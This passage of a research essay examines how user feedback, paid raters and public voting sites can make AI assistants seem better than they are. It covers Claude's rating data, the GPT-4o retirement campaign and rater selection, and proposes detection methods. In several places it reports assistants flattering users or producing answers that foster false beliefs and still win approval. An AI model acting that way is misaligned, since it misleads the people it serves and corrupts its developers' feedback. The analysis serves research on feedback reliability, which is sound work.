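- **Topics:** Users rated fewer conversations about software and more about subjects such as mental health and relationships, where the risk is higher. But the risk also rose within those subjects, so the change of topics can't be the whole explanation.
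- **New models:** Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, shortly before the sharp increase. However, the increase continued gradually over several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump.
- **More open users:** People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or to ask its advice, as they got used to it.
- **Different raters:** The people who give ratings may have changed. As Claude got better at ordinary tasks, for instance, fewer people would have had failures to complain about, and personal conversations would then make up more of the ratings.

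The researchers think several of these probably contributed, but they could not separate them. They analyzed each conversation separately and did not track users from month to month. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had no unrated conversations from 2024 to compare with the rated ones. Ratings alone cannot always distinguish a change in how people use Claude from a change in who rates it.

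The rise in approval is just as ambiguous. In October 2024, about 75.7% of ratings were thumbs-ups. If the number of thumbs-ups had stayed the same, a 40% drop in thumbs-downs would have been enough to raise approval to 84%. Such a drop could have happened because Claude's answers improved, because critics stopped rating or because critics left. The researchers sampled about 43,000 ratings from each full month, regardless of how many ratings people had submitted, so their figures don't show whether the number of thumbs-downs fell or the number of thumbs-ups rose.

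### Do users reward answers that could harm them?

Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, consistently across subjects. The share was above average even when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief because of Claude.

This fits the idea that some people reward answers that mislead them. But the grading depended partly on how the user behaved. For example, a conversation could count as moderate because the user regularly left moral judgements to Claude. The instructions for the first filter listed correcting Claude and pushing back as signs of healthy use, so a conversation in which a careful user objected to the same flattering answer might never have counted as risky. People who defer to an assistant probably like it more to begin with,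 so the comparison reflects which users are pleased with Claude as much as which answers please people. The researchers also note that they don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer.

Ratings were much lower when users seemed to regret acting on Claude's advice or accepting its value judgements. In the larger sample, for example, some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them. So at least some disappointed users give low ratings. But the researchers could recognise regret only if the person returned to the same conversation, so someone who gave the draft a thumbs-up, sent it, regretted it and never opened Claude again would count as satisfied.

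High approval doesn't necessarily carry over into training either. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out risky answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and picked the answer the reward model scored highest from larger and larger sets. Risky answers would have become more common among the picks as the sets grew if the reward model had strongly favoured them, but their share didn't change much in either direction. The reward model therefore didn't reproduce the preference found in the thumbs data, but it didn't counteract it either. The prompts were artificial and the AI grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small preference.

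In months when mental health made up more of the rated conversations, a larger share of those conversations was risky (a correlation of 0.92). For software the relationship was reversed (−0.92). These correlations don't establish that risky conversations attract users, because Sharma and colleagues explain how the pattern could arise even if everyone disliked risky answers. If Claude gave more risky answers in every subject, and people minded them least when talking about mental health, they would cut back more on other subjects, and mental health would make up a larger share of the remaining conversations. This would be a composition effect in topics instead of people. The correlations also cover only about 14 months, and any two figures that both rise steadily over that time will be highly correlated.

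### Unhappy users speak up more

The available evidence suggests that unhappy users give feedback more often than happy ones. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 148,715 ChatGPT conversations from people who had received free access in exchange for sharing their chats. The study used GPT-4 to find remarks expressing satisfaction, such as thanks, or dissatisfaction, such as a complaint about an error. GPT-4 found dissatisfied remarks in 13,582 conversations and satisfied ones in 5,447.

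Shi and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to give feedback when they are dissatisfied. The counts alone don't prove this, because nobody knows how the users who gave no feedback felt. If 20% of all conversations had gone badly, users would have given feedback on about 46% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. If about 71% had gone badly, the two rates would have been equal. The conclusion therefore holds if fewer than about 71% went badly, which seems likely for a product that people kept using.

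GPT-4 may also have undercounted the complaints. When the researchers checked its labels by hand on 50 conversations, it had found nearly three-quarters of the satisfied remarks but only about half of the dissatisfied ones. Adjusting for these errors would raise the ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied remarks from about 3.4 to nearly 6, although 50 conversations is a small sample.

Many of these critics may not have been careful users. In the conversations that people labelled by hand, about half of the dissatisfied remarks asked for a revision, which may have been ordinary editing. Only 19% pointed out a factual error, as a careful user would. People also make such remarks during a conversation to get a better answer, whereas clicking thumbs-down takes less effort but doesn't improve the answer.

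There is less evidence about clicks. In the deployment that Morandi and Viswanathan cite, the ratings fell so far below the estimated true quality that users must have rated bad interactions about nine and a half times as often as good ones. These figures come from Morandi and Viswanathan's own earlier description of their method. Claude's users gave a thumbs-up about 80% of the time over the whole period. They may have been satisfied with well over 80% of their conversations, so this figure doesn't show that Claude's critics rarely left ratings.

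All of this concerns the rating step. If careful users who find a mistake behave like other dissatisfied users, those who still use the assistant will influence the ratings disproportionately. This would slow audience sorting or even reverse it.

### Unhappy users come back less

In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023), Xiu, Cheng and colleagues at Apple used logs from a smartphone voice assistant to study whether unhappy users return. They took one request from each of about 14,000 people in August 2021, and reviewers judged about 80% of the responses helpful. They then compared people who had received an unhelpful response with similar people who had received a helpful one, allowing for differences in their devices, requests and previous activity.

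An unhelpful response made people less likely to use the assistant again soon. The effect was largest after about a day, at 3.2 percentage points, and was no longer statistically significant by about a week. Most of those affected seem to have delayed their next request instead of giving up on the assistant.

A second analysis, of 5,000 people over six months, comes closer to showing who leaves. The researchers used a score called perplexity to measure how unusual each request was. The score is higher when the wording is harder for a language model to predict. "What is the weather" scored 3.3 and "When is the full moon" scored 15.7. New users who soon dropped out averaged 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful response to high-perplexity requests as to low-perplexity ones.

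People with more demanding requests were therefore more likely to leave, as Hirschman would have expected. But an unusual request isn't a sign of a careful user, since someone may ask about the full moon and believe any answer. The assistant was also much more limited than current chatbots, and its failures were easy to notice. A modern assistant can usually answer an unusual question fluently, so people may not realise when it has failed.

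Some of the new users stayed and learned to ask simpler questions. This too can make an assistant look better when it hasn't improved. If someone tries ten kinds of request, finds that six work and then sticks to those six, the assistant's success rate with that person rises from 60% to 100%. The developer still hears from this user but no longer sees the requests that fail.

### How far can a survey be wrong?

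Xiu and colleagues worked out how much a survey of active users would overstate satisfaction. Let *s* be the share of users who are satisfied, and Δ*p* the difference in the probability of returning between satisfied and dissatisfied users. Suppose the total number of active users stays about the same, because others take the place of those who don't return, and that the same share *s* of these replacements is satisfied. Their formula then simplifies to

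measured satisfaction = *s* / (1 − (1 − *s*)Δ*p*).

Suppose 60% of users are satisfied and all of them return, but only 70% of dissatisfied users do. In a survey of returning users, 0.6/0.88, or about 68%, would be satisfied. The denominator is 0.88 because the dissatisfied users who left made up 12% of all users.

The 30-point gap is hypothetical. With the largest gap the researchers measured, 3.2 points, the survey would find 60.8%, an error of less than one point. The bias from a single bad response was therefore tiny in this assistant, but it would matter more if it built up over time. For the departure of unhappy users to explain the entire rise in Claude's approval, the number of unhappy users would have had to shrink about 4% a month faster than the number of happy users for a year, assuming no new users joined. That monthly difference is small, but the difference in Xiu and colleagues'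 data faded within about a week.

### Why critics can be both louder and fewer

Some dissatisfied users may stop using an assistant, while those who stay rate it more often than other users do. In another invented example, 600 users are satisfied and 400 are dissatisfied. Each month, 5% of the satisfied users and 15% of the dissatisfied ones rate an answer. The satisfied users all stay, and nobody changes their mind.

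| Dissatisfied users who have left | Thumbs-ups per month | Thumbs-downs per month | Approval in the ratings | Satisfaction among remaining users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | 33% | 60% |
| Half | 30 | 30 | 50% | 75% |
| Two-thirds | 30 | 20 | 60% | 82% |
| Four-fifths | 30 | 12 | 71% | 88% |

Approval more than doubles as dissatisfied users leave, even though the developer hasn't improved the assistant. At first, the ratings greatly understate how satisfied the original 1,000 people were. When two-thirds of the dissatisfied users have left, the two errors cancel out and the ratings are accurate. After that, the ratings overstate the original group's satisfaction.

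If the developer corrected only for critics rating more often, it would get the figures in the last column. These are accurate for the people who remain, but they are even further from the original 60% than the uncorrected 71% is. Statistical correction therefore has to account for both who stays and who rates.

Unhappy users may complain several times before they stop using an assistant, so a wave of thumbs-downs followed by a quiet period could mean that the developer fixed the problem or that the users who complained have left. To tell which, the developer would have to check whether those users are still active.

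### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, four months after the flattering update, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many people made the opposite complaint, that they had lost a warmer model. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). It removed the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026.

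*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each. A language model sorted the posts by content. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first protest and found signs of emotional attachment in 27%. Other users complained of losing a tool they relied on for work.

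Clearly, not all of these users were credulous. A novelist may have good reasons to prefer the way one model writes, and someone who enjoys talking to GPT-4o may still check every figure it gives them. But the campaign shows that people can become attached enough to a model to fight for it, and that a developer may listen. OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from some of its paying users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leading to changes in their personality and new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A fairly small group of committed users thus influenced the models everyone else received.

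The size of the group is hard to judge. When OpenAI announced the final retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but people on the free version couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The figure also excludes people who had already left over the change. A petition to bring the model back had almost 21,000 signatures shortly after the retirement, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026).

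Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's data were mainly about alternatives, such as switching to another company's model, so most of the campaigners were using what Hirschman called voice. However, people who had already switched had little reason to keep posting under the hashtag, so exit could have been much more common than the posts suggest.

Some users found a way to leave ChatGPT without giving up GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that they were making their own replacements before the model was retired. OpenAI also continued to offer GPT-4o to software developers, although according to Wu the most recent fixed version they could use dated from November 2024. Anyone who switched to a replacement would no longer rate answers in ChatGPT.

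If many of the people most attached to GPT-4o did leave, ChatGPT's remaining users would on average care less about warmth and might be less easily swayed by flattery. Audience sorting would then have made the audience more critical. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the studies of the campaign report how many people cancelled their subscriptions.

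## Are paid raters and public voting sites affected too?

A model's outputs have less influence over who judges them when the raters are paid. A ChatGPT user who dislikes the assistant can stop using it, but a paid rater who dislikes an answer marks it down as part of the job and moves on to the next one. The employer has more influence over who does the judging, because it decides whom to hire, whom to drop and what to pay for. On public voting sites, volunteers compare models and can leave whenever they like, although they usually can't choose which models they judge.

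### How do employers choose raters?

Much of the published detail about raters dates from before 2025 and may no longer describe what the leading companies do. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers, 50 of which used human feedback to steer large language models. Almost all of those 50 relied on crowd workers, who take small online jobs through firms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI. At least 13 used their own authors for some of the work. The research projects surveyed in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues) generally had fewer than 20 raters. Products like ChatGPT probably needed many more, but the numbers aren't public.

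Crowd workers rate answers mainly for the money. A tax adviser who could spot a wrong deduction can probably earn more by giving tax advice, so low pay keeps out some people who would check tax answers carefully. The employer causes this selection, whatever the model's answers are like. Drawing on earlier research, *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) gives the nationality, age and ethnicity of some companies' raters, but none of these shows who would notice a mistake.

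Employers also test applicants. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI compared applicants' rankings with those of its researchers and scored the answers applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. According to Coyne, OpenAI used a flexible cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers. In the same year, 2022, Anthropic chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with a model. It banned a few people for very poor work but didn't filter the rest by agreement.

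Lodoen and Orchard put agreement at 76% for OpenAI's raters and 63% for Anthropic's. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. The gap could mean that OpenAI's raters were more reliable, or only that OpenAI had turned away people who disagreed.

Such a filter can remove either careful or credulous people, depending on whose answers it treats as correct. Suppose 60% of applicants are credulous, and 30 of 100 test questions contain a flaw that only careful people notice. Everyone agrees on the other 70. If the employer compares each applicant with the majority, careful applicants score 70% and fail a 75% cut-off. If it compares them with researchers who noticed the flaws, the credulous applicants fail instead. Filtering by the majority's answers would raise agreement between two randomly chosen raters from about 86% to 100%, which would look like better data.

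Researchers aren't always a reliable standard either. In a 2019 project described by Kaufmann and colleagues, hired workers agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. But the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on a small sample, so many of the workers' apparent errors may have been reasonable differences of opinion.

Screening raters with a reasoning test might make a pool more careful. Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave people such a test and then had them judge GPT-4's answers to reasoning questions twice. High scorers gave the same verdict both times in 92% of cases, compared with 45% for low scorers. High scorers were also closer to the expert labels. This is weak evidence because the experiment had only ten participants and one doctoral student wrote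 all the expert labels.

### Does the job discourage checking?

If an employer pays per comparison, checking costs the rater money. At 50 cents each, someone who takes 90 seconds earns $20 an hour, while someone who spends five minutes looking up the facts earns $6. The careful rater may quit or stop checking. The employer sets the rate, but the model's outputs also affect this pay gap, because longer answers with better-hidden mistakes take longer to check.

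Survey researchers call settling for a quick, easy response "satisficing", and Kaufmann and colleagues expected it to affect RLHF. In 2023 they knew of no RLHF study that directly tested how raters' motivation affects the quality of their judgements. Harm from paying raters per item is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

Careful raters may also have less influence on hard questions. If raters can skip questions, a careful one may skip an answer they can't verify, while a credulous one sees nothing wrong and approves it. The employer allows skipping, but the AI's outputs determine which questions get skipped. We lack good evidence on how often this happens.

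Being unable to skip a comparison creates a different problem. Kirk and colleagues found that most projects didn't let raters reject both answers. A careful rater who finds a serious error in each must still pick one, perhaps for its tone, and the reward model is then trained on that choice as if it were approval.

Task design also affects whether raters quit. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which people kept going longer when they could tell a learning system what to do than when they could only grade what it had done. Graders who like to explain what is wrong might therefore be among the first to tire of choosing the better of two answers. Outputs could also drive some raters away directly, for instance by being disturbing to read, but that would select for people who can tolerate such material, who aren't necessarily less careful.

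### What are raters for?

Having credulous people in a rater pool isn't always a fault. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, one of which takes two forms, and each requires a different pool.

| Role of the raters | Who should judge | Reason to exclude someone |
|---|---|---|
| Standing in for the designers | People who judge as the designers would | They differ too much from the designers |
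| Supplying evidence about facts | People who know the subject | They lack the relevant knowledge |
| Supplying evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Not for disagreeing |
| Holding authority over what the model should do | A random, representative sample | Not for disagreeing |

A company should ask people who know about drugs whether a drug dose is correct, because that is a question of fact, and losing careful raters does obvious damage there. On Coyne's account, raters with authority should decide whether an assistant should take sides in a political controversy. They would act as a small legislature, whose authority comes from representing the public. Removing its credulous members would undermine that authority, just as removing its careful members would.

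Coyne leaves style largely to the designers, who have a legitimate interest in how their product speaks. On this view, a company could tell its raters to mark down flattery even if most of the public enjoys it.

Raters often judge all of this with one click. Coyne criticises InstructGPT's instructions for asking raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard to apply. He recommends collecting separate judgements on each quality, each from a suitable pool of raters. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against style.

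The distinction is also a reason not to remove dissenters automatically. If a company asks raters what their community finds offensive and then drops those who disagree with its staff, it no longer measures the community's view. Coyne calls this self-defeating. The company can also mislead the public by presenting its own preferences as the judgement of independent people.

### Can working conditions change raters' judgement?

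The same raters may also judge differently after months of stressful work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user, but they report no test of this hypothesis. Most evidence that such work causes strain comes from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. There is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

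In their model, if a fraction *f* of judgements come from people under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing a given answer by δ, the overall probability becomes

*p* = *p*₀ + *f*δ,

where *p*₀ is the probability without strain. If a fifth of judgements come from strained raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Hiring more people under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift. It may not even add much independent information. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the sample is only as informative as 48 independent raters. All these values are illustrative.

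The most direct test would check whether individual raters' preference for answers that validate the user grows as they see more distressing material, but only companies and their contractors have that data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan an audit that outsiders could run. They would give models 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure whether excessive validation is concentrated in the emotional ones. Their pilot would test the measurements on three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B. A positive result wouldn't show that strained raters caused the pattern, since a company may have made its model warm on purpose.

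Strain could raise approval of comforting answers just as audience sorting could, but with the same people judging.

### Do experts and crowd workers disagree?

Experts and crowd workers sometimes judge the same answers differently, so it can matter which of them an employer hires. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups using a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts had judged each pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting ties as verdicts, and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

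These were probably the easier pairs. Across all 10,461 pairs, the two experts disagreed with each other about half the time. The share of pairs with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on how Jha resolved split votes, so the size of the difference between the groups is uncertain, although the difference is real.

The experts and the crowd nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order. Switching from experts to the crowd typically changed a model's win rate by about two percentage points, too little to alter this ranking. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would change place in a ranking of ten evenly spaced models.

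A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so Jha suspects it would pick up more of the disagreement than a ranking does. He didn't test this, and the harm would depend on whether the differences were random or consistently in one direction, as credulity would make them. The dataset shows that the groups differ, but not which was right or whether the crowd was more easily flattered.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that researchers in 2021 found a correlation close to zero between experts' and crowd workers' average ratings. The crowd workers also tended to give similar scores for different qualities, which is known as a halo effect. A rater affected in this way might miss inaccuracies in a fluent text and give it a high mark for accuracy too.

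The crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did in their first round. The crowd scored 0.49 and the experts 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts reached 0.71 in a second round, but an employer that looked only at first-round agreement would have preferred the crowd.

Experts can reasonably disagree, though. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication experts mostly agreed about how empathic a conversation was, but they disagreed often enough that the researchers advise against treating the experts' ratings as correct answers.

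Replacing raters with AI judges may not bring back the experts' view. Jha tested three open models, and the judgments of all three matched the crowd's more often than the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. He suggests that the reason could be training on crowd workers' preferences, but he couldn't check what data the developers had used. A company that replaced crowd workers with such judges could still train its next model on preferences close to theirs.

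### Who votes on public sites?

On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Developers pay attention to the results. LMArena has reported more than 3 million votes on over 400 models, and more than 300 pre-release model tests.

The site chooses the models at random in its main mode, which limits sorting because voters can't avoid a model they dislike while continuing to judge the rest. But if careful people tire of the site and leave, every model has fewer careful judges, and models that appeal to credulous voters move up the ranking.

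Most Arena voters don't stay long. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the site's records from May 2023 to August 2024. They contain 1.8 million votes from about 492,000 identifiers based on network addresses, an average of fewer than four votes each. In the main sample, the most active 1% of identifiers accounted for 22% of the votes. People in the same school or office can share an address, so an identifier isn't always one person. The records have no information about voters' expertise.

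*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists Arena's safeguards against cheating, such as detecting bots and limiting votes from each address. These keep out fake voters but don't test whether real voters can recognise a wrong answer.

The French government's site, compar:IA, opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that the site requires no account and collects no information about age, occupation or education. They believe its voters are unusually interested in AI or digital tools. Schools and universities use the site widely, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme.

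A class told to compare two chatbots may include pupils who would never have chosen to vote. That could broaden the audience, but it could also bring in people who know little about what they ask. Termignon and colleagues can't measure either effect without knowing who voted. They also think professionals seldom submit confidential work, because the site may publish their prompts. A lawyer, who would be most careful with a contract, might therefore vote only on something like a recipe.

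Some sites collect more information about their users. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that asks people to compare answers during ordinary chats, and breaks down the results by users' level of education. But education is only a rough guide to who would notice an error in a particular answer.

### Do voters reward style over accuracy?

Voters respond to how an answer looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that adjusting for answer length and formatting changed the order of models on Arena. Arena has shown adjusted rankings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

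In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 French-language votes from compar:IA in which people had picked a winner. They estimated how each feature of an answer was related to winning, after adjusting for which models had written the answers. In an otherwise even contest, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival won about 54% of the time, or 53% after they also adjusted for length and language. A more varied vocabulary had a similar association, at 54%.

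Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In an otherwise even contest, it raised the chance of winning to 57% when people voted after one question, but only to 52% after two or more. People who ask follow-up questions may be less swayed by formatting, or they may ask different kinds of questions. The researchers warn that the number of questions doesn't show how carefully anyone read.

Small advantages like these can have a large effect on a crowded ranking. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features they measured, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. In July 2026, turning on the live site's own style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

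Bold headings can make a correct answer easier to use, so none of this proves that voters prefer style to accuracy. If formatting had mostly misled voters, adjusting for it should have brought the ranking closer to tests of ability. But among 38 models, the ranking's correlation with a broad index of capabilities was 0.72 before the adjustment and 0.70 after it, a difference that could easily be chance.

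Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It gives examples in which people chose an invented answer over an accurate one, including an answer that made up a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. These examples show that voters can miss obvious mistakes, but the review is poor evidence of how often they do, because Surge AI sells the work of paid raters and benefits if people distrust volunteers.

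### Are Arena's voters becoming less critical?

Arena's voters became harder to please, whereas one would expect them to become easier to please if audience sorting had been making them more credulous. Besides choosing a winner or a tie, voters can say that both answers are bad, and Chen and colleagues measured how often they did so for pairs of models that never changed. The share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

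Voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month became harsher by 1.9 points a month, so the change wasn't only due to different people voting. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Changes in the prompts, the site's design and the length of answers didn't explain the trend. The most likely explanation is that people had got used to better AI, although the records don't show which other assistants they had used.

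Voters who had already cast at least ten votes rejected both answers 2.6 percentage points more often than other voters in the same month. Experience may make people more demanding, or demanding people may stay longer. Either would counteract the kind of sorting in the two-styles example, where the critics left first.

People can become harder to please without judging more carefully. They may reject an answer because they have spotted an error or because they now expect a livelier one, and Chen and colleagues couldn't tell which reason applied.

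A vote against both answers also has limited influence on which model ranks higher. Suppose two answers contain the same serious error, but one is more polished. Fifty careful voters reject both. Of 50 credulous voters, 40 choose the polished answer and ten choose the other. The polished answer gets 80% of the votes for a winner, or a score of 65% if each rejection counts as half a win for both models. Under either method, the credulous voters decide the winner even though the careful voters also took part.

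This doesn't seem to have distorted Arena's ranking in 2024. As more people rejected both answers, fewer picked a winner, but the higher-rated model in each pair still won about two-thirds of the remaining decisions. That share would probably have changed if the people who stopped picking winners had preferred different models from those who continued. But the ratings came from the same voters, so the ranking would have been just as stable if most of them had preferred polished mistakes from the start.

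## How can a developer tell that its audience has become less critical?

Because some pairs of models stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, Chen and colleagues could see that Arena's voters had become harsher. An assistant keeps changing, so its developer has no such fixed comparison. When approval rises, the answers may have improved, the same people may have become easier to please, or the critics may have left or stopped rating. Clinical researchers, survey researchers and companies that run online experiments have long had to deal with people dropping out of their data. A developer could adapt their methods to look for audience sorting, starting with counts that cost almost nothing before trying methods that require recruiting and paying people.

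### Count people at every step

For each version, a developer can record how many people used it, how many were still using it a month later, how many were asked for a rating and how many answered. Clinical researchers keep similar records. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists what they should report about a randomised trial, including how many participants they assigned to each treatment, how many they lost and why, and how many they had data for at each point.

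A rate without its counts can mislead. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which Microsoft moved a block of links further up the MSN home page. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but its click-through rate fell by 40% because people saw the block three times as often. The paper recommends always showing the two counts behind a rate beside it. When Claude's approval rose, for example, monthly totals of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs would have shown whether the thumbs-downs had fallen.

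Counts show that people are missing, but not which people or why. Fewer thumbs-downs could mean that the assistant is making fewer mistakes rather than that critical users have left. The counts also leave out anyone who never signed up because of what they heard about the assistant's manner.

### Keep people who leave in the comparison

In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to versions, so the two groups start out alike. They stay alike only if both versions lose the same kinds of people. Suppose the developer in the two-style example gives each style to 500 careful and 500 credulous users. Each month, A keeps 95% of both careful and credulous users, while B keeps 95% of credulous users but only 80% of careful ones.

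| After three months | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People still using it | 857 | 685 |
| Users who approve | 514 | 420 |
| Approval among people still using it | 60% | 61% |
| Approving users as a share of everyone assigned | 51% | 42% |

B has the higher approval rate among the people who remain, but a much lower one among everyone who started. The last row underrates both styles because it counts everyone who left as a failure, and some people leave for unrelated reasons. But it shows a loss that the usual approval rate leaves out.

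Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) simulated the same mistake in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value...*, using the example of a streaming service that adds advertisements between programmes. They added invented effects to two weeks of real click data from 41,768 users, including a higher rate of leaving among people who saw the extra advertisements. Among active users, the advertisements raised clicks at first and made almost no difference in the long run. When the researchers also counted the people who had left, the expected total of future clicks fell. Because the researchers chose the rate of leaving, the simulation shows what this check can catch but not how often companies need it.

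Microsoft automatically tests whether the number of users in each group of an experiment matches the planned split. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, nobody sees an experiment's results until it passes this test, and about 6% of its experiments fail. In one, MSN increased the number of pictures in a carousel from 12 to 16. Some people used the new carousel so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them, which made engagement seem to drop. When the team fixed this, the result reversed. Microsoft points out that the missing users are often the ones the change affected most.

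The company flags a mismatch only if chance would produce one at least that large less than once in 2,000 experiments. In the example, the test would easily flag 857 users against 685, but it would not flag the first month's 950 against 875. A developer that knows it assigned 1,000 people to each style could detect the difference in the first month by comparing the two retention rates directly, 95% against 87.5%.

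### Check who left, not just how many

The kind of people who remain can change even when the groups' losses are equal, as with the paid participants in the three-week assistant experiment. Researchers therefore also compare the remaining members of each group on characteristics they recorded before the experiment.

Skipping this step can produce misleading results. *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* (Zhou and Fishbach, 2016) found that 30% to 50% of participants quit some standard online experiments, and that the losses differed between conditions. Zhou and Fishbach then deliberately used this problem to produce absurd results, such as people who thought about eyeliner appearing to weigh about 23 pounds less than people who thought about aftershave. Collins reports in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* that this happened because 43% of those who finished the eyeliner task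 were women, compared with 30% for aftershave.

A more believable false result came from a study of 198 people. Everyone gave their views on gun control, half had to write an explanation of their position, and then everyone gave their views again. Explaining seemed to make people more supportive of gun control, but the average moved because opponents had left. In the group that had to write, 36% quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody in the other group quit.

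In *Data Replicada #6* (2020), Joe and Leif of the research blog Data Colada describe a study that careful people seem to have quit. They asked some online workers to write about three times when resources had been scarce, and others to write about three things they had done in the past week. Everyone who continued then judged the quality of ten computer monitors from their prices alone. More people quit the scarcity task, which was probably hard to do honestly but easy to fake by typing something like "good". Joe read every answer and judged that 23.4% of the remaining workers in the scarcity group had not followed the instructions, against 11.1% in the other group. These workers' ratings were less closely related to price. Because the scarcity group had a larger share of them, writing about scarcity seemed to weaken people's belief that expensive monitors are better, but there was no sign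 of this effect among workers who had followed the instructions.

The original researchers replied that they found no such imbalance in their own data. Joe also knew which group each worker belonged to when he judged the answers, although he says most cases were obvious. And a tedious writing task may drive away different people than a flattering chatbot would. Still, the case shows that losing careful people from one group can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Joe and Leif tried to prevent this by putting a boring task before the random assignment, hoping to catch careless workers early. Fewer people quit overall, but the scarcity group still lost more.

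Academic researchers often skip these checks. *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023) reviewed all 131 experimental articles in one specialist journal. About 60% never mentioned people dropping out, and only three clearly analysed the problem and adjusted for it.

### Invite people at random to rate

A developer can also pick current users at random, ask each to rate a randomly chosen answer, and compare their approval rate with that of users who click a thumb unprompted. If careful users of style B click half as often as credulous ones, the thumbs data show 63% approval on the first day, while a random sample would show 55% if everyone replied. The developer can tell from the eight-point gap that critics are less likely to click.

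This comparison does not detect critics who have left, because the developer invites only people who still use the assistant. By month six, the volunteers would show 72% approval and the random sample 67%. The gap would have narrowed to less than six points only because fewer careful users who don't volunteer feedback remain, and the developer could mistake this for progress.

People can also ignore an invitation. If careful users decline it as often as they ignore the thumbs, both methods give 63% and the developer sees no gap. The developer therefore needs to report how many people it invited and how many replied. Zhou and Fishbach halved drop-out in one experiment by telling people how important it was to finish and having them type a promise to answer open-ended questions. A developer could try something similar, though people who have just made a promise may read more carefully than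 usual.

### Follow up the people who left

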